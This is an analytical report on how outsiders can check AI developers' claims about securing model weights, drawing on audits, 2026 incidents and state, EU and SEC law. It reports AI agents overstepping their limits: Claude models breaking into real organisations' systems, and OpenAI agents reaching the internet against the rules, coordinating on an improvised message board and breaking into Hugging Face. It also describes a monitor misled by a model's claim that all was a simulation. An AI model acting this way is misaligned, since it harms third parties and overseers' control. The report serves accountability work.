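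Even AAL-2 would not be enough to verify some of developers' claims. Auditors at that level can catch basic failures of security controls, but they assume that their samples are representative, so they could miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a server they never examined. They would directly verify every important part of a company's security only at AAL-3. A well-designed test attack could fill part of this gap sooner, because attackers look for unlisted copies. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that in penetration testing, active attacks often reveal more than a checklist does.

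### The developers' own view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, takes a more cautious position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' practices and recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement internal work rather than replace it. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how deeply they look, and gives them only the information they need.

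The document covers models and explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance. It says developers must protect model weights from assessors, but it doesn't discuss having assessors check how the weights are protected.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. In the Forum's favour, few organisations can do this work well, and every outsider with deep access is another possible source of leaks. But the Forum also recognises that documents describe how a system is supposed to work, which may not be how it runs. That is an argument for letting outsiders examine the system itself.

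The Forum's worry about leaks is a weak reason to do without a public verdict on weight security. Anthropic and OpenAI say they already let outside penetration testers attack their infrastructure, so they have accepted most of that risk. A public verdict would add the risk of one more person reading the results, but it would also let the public hear from someone who had read them and didn't work for the developer.

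## Comparing the statements with security incidents

Most readers have no inside access, but they can compare a developer's statements with its security incidents. For each incident, a reader looks for a published statement about the same system, the same kind of attacker and the same period, and then picks one of three verdicts. The incident *contradicts* the statement if the statement can't be true given what happened. It *weakens* the statement if the statement can still be true but the incident is surprising given what readers took the statement to mean. Otherwise it leaves the statement *untouched*.

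If a criminal gang tricked an employee out of a password and copied the weights of a current Claude model, the theft would contradict Anthropic's claim under its ASL-3 standard, which covers criminal gangs. The same theft by a foreign intelligence service would not contradict the claim, because the standard excludes such attackers. Neither theft would contradict the sentence about regularly engaging "world-class penetration testers", since a company can hire excellent testers and still lose its weights. Almost any incident is consistent with a vague statement, so the lack of a contradicting incident is no evidence that the statement is true.

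Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a theft of model weights in the three 2026 cases below. The cases mainly test the companies' monitoring and their partners' systems.

| Case | Began | Who noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during hacking evaluations | January 2026 | Anthropic, in a review that started on July 23 | July 30; the January case on September 9 |
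| Contractors misused an Anthropic API key | Several weeks before a tip in April | An outsider | August 14 |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Forbidden internet access from May 26, break-in from July 11 | An OpenAI team saw signs in late May; Hugging Face stopped the break-in; an OpenAI alert followed on July 19 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |

### Claude models in other organisations' systems

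Developers measure a model's hacking ability with exercises in which it has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems instead. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic started looking for such cases two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It found the three within a day and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

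In July, Anthropic dated the earliest known case to April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

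These incidents don't undermine the ASL-3 claim about weights, because nobody was trying to steal weights and, according to Anthropic, the evaluations ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. On August 31, Anthropic wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor", although in the same post it blamed the incidents partly on "a failure of operational security". Both statements can be true if the failure was in how Anthropic oversaw a partner. Anthropic also relies on partners to protect weights, because cloud companies host its models. Irregular is a different kind of partner, so the incidents don't contradict Anthropic's assurance that the cloud companies have equivalent controls, but they give readers a reason to ask how Anthropic checks those controls.

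The incidents weaken the impression that Anthropic monitors its models wherever they run. The METR staff member's attack on the monitoring of internal agents could find flaws in that monitoring, but could not reveal that nobody was closely watching a partner's machines. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

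Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its monitors. The blocking monitors it had built since the incidents reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor reviews transcripts after the fact, and Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. The model had written in its reasoning that everything was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. None of the developers' statements about penetration tests includes a finding this exact and unflattering about a defence.

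In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In September it withdrew that view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. A company's first account of an incident is often provisional, so it helps to note its date and look for corrections.

In the August 31 post, Anthropic also reports that since April it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and that it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It doesn't say how many accounts had access before or have it now.

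### The contractors' API key

According to The Next Web, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block content about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its August risk report that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks.

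A stolen key allows someone to use a model but not to copy it, so this case does not contradict the claim about weight theft either. It is less reassuring about detection, because the route had been open for several weeks and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. When a developer reports a fast response, readers should check whether the time was measured from the intrusion or from its discovery.

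The contractors worked on the same platforms where Anthropic had left its biological classifiers switched off for eleven months. Anthropic now writes that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has corrected its published rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The omission also matters for infrastructure tests, because a platform left out of the risk analysis could easily be left out of the list of systems to attack.

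The case may have become public earlier. On April 22, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson saying the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. The model, month and type of partner match, but that doesn't prove it was the same case.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

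OpenAI's detection failed differently, because its staff saw part of the problem but didn't recognise it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what the message board meant. They fixed the immediate faults, and the evaluations resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a June alert had not stopped the evaluation either.

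The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the timeline from an OpenAI talk, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

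In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment". That may describe the design, but OpenAI's later timeline shows that the agents first reached the internet on May 26, so the environment wasn't isolated in any ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI also wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but it is much less reassuring given that there were signs in late May.

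The incident doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about SpecterOps, because the agents moved through research infrastructure, which that statement doesn't mention. The Preparedness Framework requires red-teaming of research systems, but the incident doesn't contradict that either, because OpenAI could have carried out every required exercise and still missed these weaknesses. It does give reason to doubt that such exercises find the important weaknesses.

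Unlike the other two, this case also raises the question of whether the agents could have read model weights. By July 19, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had accessed credentials for several internal systems. In its August post, OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but it doesn't include weights in that list. The weights it discusses are those of the research model that did most of the hacking, which it encrypted and closed to researchers. It also promises tighter control of access to weights in general. None of this shows that the agents could reach any weights, since the cluster ran virtual machines for research and may have held none. A journalist could ask OpenAI whether an administrator of that cluster,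 or anyone with the credentials the agents found, could have read a copy of a model.

### What the investigators were asked to examine

OpenAI let outsiders study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Two of them work for METR, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

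Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved. According to Redwood's copy of their report, they covered June 26 to July 13, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out late May, when staff first saw the signs, and July 19, when the agents took over the research cluster. The report is therefore good evidence about how the agents worked together, but it is little help in explaining why OpenAI was slow to notice them or establishing whether its weights were exposed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

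According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should also trace an incident's cause back through the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a report that METR published on November 5 after eleven weeks of research at Anthropic. That report is separate from the investigation of the incidents and covers how fast AI is accelerating the company's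 research.

### An argument from public documents

Outsiders can also test a statement without an incident, by checking whether it is consistent with other public facts. The best example is Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong about version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The argument has four steps.

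1. Anthropic promises to be highly protected against theft of its weights by, among others, "corporate espionage teams".
2. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many regions, so copies of the weights must sit in many of those companies' data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, the company's own espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
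4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights. Anthropic's own paper on protecting models in data centres lists precautions that most data centres don't yet take.

Habryka concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its promise. He puts the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at only about 6 per cent, but argues that Anthropic promised in its policy to protect against such a team whether or not anyone tries.

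Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including cloud platforms, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because the policy had excluded "sophisticated insiders" since May 2025. He also doubted that the cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. Habryka answered that "insiders" naturally means Anthropic's own staff. He thought the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the size of the group and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

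The difference between these defences matters for testing, because a red team playing a data-centre technician could settle whether Anthropic had broken its promise only if data-centre staff are in scope. Later in the discussion, Karnofsky moved towards including them. He said that he considered partner employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, to be in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he didn't know all the details.

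This left the fourth step in dispute. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in those claims. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. For Amazon, the review is better evidence than Habryka's general point because a named outside firm examined a specific claim and published its conclusion, but it doesn't cover Google's or Microsoft's data centres.

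Habryka showed that the promise was ambiguous, but he did not show that anyone could take the weights. Two people at Anthropic gave him clarifications that the policy itself did not contain, but their comments are weaker evidence than a revised policy because they are not binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the 2026 rewrite, so anyone citing Habryka's argument today should say that it applies to the earlier version.

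### A legislator's questions

A member of Congress can question a specific company and publish the questions it doesn't answer. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about the July incidents, and Anthropic replied on August 24. In his September 2 follow-up, Casar (2026) describes what the company conceded and what it left out.

Anthropic had conceded that the earliest incident it then knew of dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Casar noted that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and concluded from both facts that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His inference is fair. Anthropic had the dates all along, but in its July post it stressed that it found the cases in a "proactive review".

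The questions Anthropic left unanswered are just as useful. Casar asked whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week after his second letter it disclosed a fourth. Anthropic had found the missed transcripts in August, so it may or may not have known about them when it replied on August 24. Casar also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer to the last question would show whether a misbehaving model could get to the weights.

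Casar also used OpenAI's admission that staff had seen warning signs in May to question Anthropic. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before July 23, whether anyone had kept network logs, and whose job it was to read them. These questions are harder to answer with general assurances than "Do you monitor your evaluations?", because the company has to name the person or team who read the logs or admit that nobody did.

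Casar was also right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because the company had not released the logs. On September 9, Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 case and reported how its classifiers performed on the first three incidents. Outsiders can now examine one of the four cases. A letter from one member of Congress can't compel an answer, and the timing doesn't show that Casar's letters caused the release, since Anthropic had promised in July to publish that transcript.

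### What a clean record is worth

A developer may point out that nobody is known to have stolen its weights. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company's security is strong or weak. Suppose also that, over some period, the chance of no known theft is 0.99 if security is strong and 0.90 if it is weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that security is strong after a clean record:

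(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.495 / 0.945 ≈ 0.52

The clean record raises the reader's estimate of the chance of strong security only from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent, because most companies with weak security would have a clean record too. With the same numbers, a known theft would lower the estimate much more, to 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9 per cent.

The 0.90 is the chance of no known theft under weak security, so it depends on how often thefts are discovered. It could come from a 30 per cent chance that thieves succeed and a one in three chance that anyone finds out. If only one theft in ten came to light, the chance of a clean record under weak security would rise to 0.97, and the reader would end up at 50.5 per cent. A thief copying weights would try to hide, and the 2026 cases also suggest that the lower rate of discovery deserves some weight. Two of the organisations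 that Claude entered had noticed nothing, and Anthropic needed months and a competitor's disclosure to find entries recorded in its own transcripts.

The numbers are invented, and a reader who thinks weak security almost always leads to a public theft would use a lower figure than 0.90. But even at 0.70, the clean record would raise the reader's estimate only to about 59 per cent. In the earlier example, one failed attack by the stronger outside team raised it from 50 to about 77 per cent.

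## What the law makes developers publish or show to regulators

Governments can compel a company to answer questions, which a journalist or a single member of Congress cannot do. Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, the European Union has its AI Act, and US securities rules cover publicly traded companies. None of these requires a developer to tell the public whether outsiders have tried to copy its model weights. They do punish some false statements, and a few let an auditor or regulator ask for more information.

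To see how they differ, suppose a developer writes in its safety framework, "Every year, an outside firm tries to copy our model weights", and then skips a year without telling anyone.

### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten topics. Two of the topics could lead a developer to mention outside security tests. One is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, and the other is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and check whether the safeguards work.

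The law doesn't define "unreleased" weights. The term could mean weights the developer hasn't published, which would include those of every current Claude model. It could also mean the weights of models that haven't launched, in which case a developer's framework could leave out the copies on the servers that answer customers. New York and Illinois use the same phrase, so their laws have the same ambiguity.

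The requirement to write about third parties also allows a narrow reading. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so an outside test of the servers that hold the model's weights could count as checking a safeguard. But a developer that describes only outside tests of its model's behaviour would also have covered the topic. The law requires the developer to describe its approach but doesn't require any test.

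According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text does not require audits.

The developer in the invented case has broken the law, because the law requires it to follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn that nobody had carried out the test. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the main duties cover. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

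A developer whose framework never promised a security test can skip the test every year without breaking the California law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise leaving the promise out, so the law may encourage vague frameworks. The law does make it harder to remove a promise quietly, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In June 2026, xAI replaced its claim that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker. If the document containing that claim was xAI's framework under the law and the change was material, xAI had to publish a justification.

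### False statements and redactions

California bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they have carried out and complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The penalties section covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it.

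The first ban can apply to blog posts and security pages as well as frameworks. Anthropic's sentence about "world-class penetration testers" clearly concerns the management of catastrophic risk, because it is about protecting the weights and appears in a report on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's statement about SpecterOps is in a more general post on security, so the attorney general would have to argue that the ban covers it. The ban probably doesn't cover xAI's statement about the yearly test of its customer application, because that page is mostly about customers' data. A false claim there would fall under general consumer-protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

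Anthropic and OpenAI made these statements in 2025, before the law applied. A court would have to decide whether a company "makes" a statement again by leaving it on its website. Either way, the ban can do little about vague statements, since a company that says it tests "regularly" could argue that it never promised a particular interval.

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require the developer to send the full text to anyone during that time.

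These rules cover only what a developer has written. If the framework never mentions a penetration test, the developer has nothing to redact or explain. A redaction with a stated reason can therefore be more informative than a document with no redactions, since it reveals that the information exists.

### Thefts and internal reports

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set themselves. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They need not mention how well the company protects its model weights from theft, because they concern what the models might do inside the company.

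Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that discovers a theft has nothing to report under this category until someone is hurt, which may be long after the theft. The law's other categories, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, would not cover a theft that has harmed no one either. From January 2027, the Office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information. If that report mentions no thefts, that will therefore be weak evidence that none took place.

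### Employees who know about a missed test

In the invented case, an employee is most likely to expose the missed test. California protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards the weights would normally qualify. Covered employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't protect reports to journalists.

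If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law.

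Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, so the law does not protect outside penetration testers. These testers are among those who know best what a test covered and whether the developer described it honestly, but the law does not stop a confidentiality clause in their firm's contract from keeping them quiet.

### What developers have written under the law

Mandatory frameworks have not always led developers to say more about security tests than they had said voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links attack tests to the model weights but scores 2, while the passage on audits in its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework scores 3. Only the Preparedness Framework promises public summaries of audit findings. xAI's June framework does not mention penetration tests.

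A company with two frameworks can also choose where to put a promise. California's penalty for breaking a commitment applies to the framework that the developer publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to enforce than one in its Frontier Compliance Framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents. Readers can check whether a promise about testing appears in the same words in the compliance document.

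### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's wording on frameworks, false statements and redactions. One difference that could matter for tests is that a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, including the security of unreleased weights and the use of third parties. A framework that only lists "penetration testing" would therefore be easier to challenge in New York than in California.

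A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the law, and the Act includes a section on rulemaking. Since 2017, the department has required the banks and insurers it supervises to have penetration tests, so its staff have experience asking when a test took place and what it covered, though the AI law does not require a test.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

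| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must contain on security | How the developer approaches it | In detail, how the developer handles it | How the developer approaches it |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
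| Theft of weights without injury | Not reportable as theft | Not reportable as theft | Not reportable as theft |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes, with a right to sue | None in this law | Yes, but no right to sue under this law |

The New York penalties come from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, compares who may sue in each state. Illinois and California have the same anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's as an advance on California. California gives employees a stronger remedy than Illinois does.

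The Illinois audit is the most likely way for the missed test to become public without a whistleblower. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its framework, so they would ask for that year's test report and find that there was none. They must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It could redact a server's name on security grounds, but it would struggle to justify hiding the fact that no test took place.

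The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The published report must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. A reader could tell from it whether the auditor saw a penetration test report or only a policy about penetration tests.

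The audit has three weaknesses as evidence about weight security. Auditors need access to technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", which isn't the same as experience of breaking into networks. They also check the developer against its own framework, so a developer that promised no attack test can pass without one. And the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy of the audit report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who has seen the full text. If an unredacted copy does reach the state, the Act exempts it from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to receive some.

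New York may also start requiring third-party verification. A bill from May 2026 would add it to the RAISE Act, but the bill was still in committee in July, according to the copy kept by Smith Moses (2026), which tracks legislation. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state. Neither version would require anyone to attack a developer's network, but registration would help readers find out who an auditor is. Anyone relying on either measure should read its current text.

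### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and a provider may choose another way to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

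According to the security professionals' association ASIS International, that chapter covers insiders as well as outsiders and applies over a model's whole life. The Code requires signatories to write down a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers their defences are meant to stop, and then adopt measures to reach it. Knowing which attackers a developer had in mind is essential for judging its tests. xAI's June framework also uses the term "Security Goal".

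The Code also encourages testing. Signatories recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" whether their safeguards work. The bug-bounty company HackerOne had urged the Code's drafters to include red teaming, ways for outsiders to report flaws, and bug bounties. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, HackerOne writes that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne sells some of these services, so its claim is only a reason to check for them in the Code's list of security measures. The independent outsiders who feature most prominently in the Code examine models. METR (2025) based a template framework on the Code, and the template's contents list puts "independent external assessors" under monitoring after release and lists security mitigations separately.

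The public learns less than the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories give the Office their unredacted framework and a report on each new model that covers its security measures. They publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

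The Code has stricter rules on theft than the three states do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if no one was injured. The report goes to the authorities, so the public may not learn of the breach.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can send a provider a binding request for documents and information, and it can demand access to a model. A request could cover every item of the specificity score, from the testers' starting access to the repairs. A provider that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million in California. This fine doesn't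 apply to misleading statements on a public web page, though such a statement may lead the Commission to send a request. The Commission has to keep any business secrets it receives confidential.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

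The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A developer that ignored it would lose some reputation but pay no fine. The external auditor could still be useful if the audit included access to model weights and the developer published the auditor's name and conclusions. Without those details, "we have an external auditor under the White House accord" would earn 1 point, for mentioning an outsider. A company that falsely claimed to have passed such an audit might break California's ban on misleading statements, so the accord could have legal effects through state law.

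### What listed companies tell investors

Since the end of 2023, US securities rules have required companies to include a section on cybersecurity, Item 1C, in their annual reports on Form 10-K. The company must describe how it manages material risks from cyber threats and state whether it uses "assessors, consultants, auditors, or other third parties" to do so. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta file these reports.

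The rule requires a company to say whether it uses outsiders, but not to name them or describe a test. "We engage third parties to assess our security programme" would be enough on this point and would score 2, for the target and the tester. The disclosure also covers the whole business, so even a mention of outside penetration tests wouldn't show that anyone had tried to reach the weights. The reports are most useful for comparing years, because companies file them on a fixed schedule and the old versions stay public. If a company mentioned penetration tests one year but not the next, an analyst could ask why.

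Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a leading model's weights could well qualify. For Alphabet or Microsoft, this rule is more likely than the state laws to lead to public disclosure, although the company itself judges whether the incident is material, and the US attorney general can delay disclosure for national security reasons.

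A developer whose shares aren't listed doesn't file this kind of annual report. If OpenAI or Anthropic lists its shares, the first place to look is the risk factors section of its prospectus. The passage on outside assessors isn't required until the first annual report.

Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can sue companies over false statements to investors. In 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, which Russian intelligence had hacked, partly over a security statement on its website that made specific claims, for example about passwords and about following a NIST framework. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, including claims based on press releases and blog posts, which he found too general to mislead investors, but let the fraud claims about the website statement go ahead. The SEC dropped the case in November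 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The ruling shows that, as under California's law, a company takes much more legal risk when it makes a precise claim about its security than when it makes a vague one such as "world-class".

### What each instrument would bring to light

The table applies the seven items of the specificity score to a test in which outsiders try to copy a developer's weights. Each entry names who would learn the detail because of the law or agreement, and a dash means nobody would have to be told. "In outline" means a general phrase is enough. The Illinois row assumes the developer has promised such a test in its framework.

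| Instrument | Target | Tester | Access | Attacker | Timing | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public, in outline | Public, in outline | – | – | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public, in more detail | Public, in more detail | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 audit, from 2028 | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor; public if the developer missed the test | Auditor | Auditor |
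| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, in outline | – | – | AI Office, through the Security Goal | – | – | – |
| Binding request under the EU AI Act | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office, if it asks |
| White House accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
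| US annual report, listed companies only | – | Public, in outline | – | – | – | – | – |
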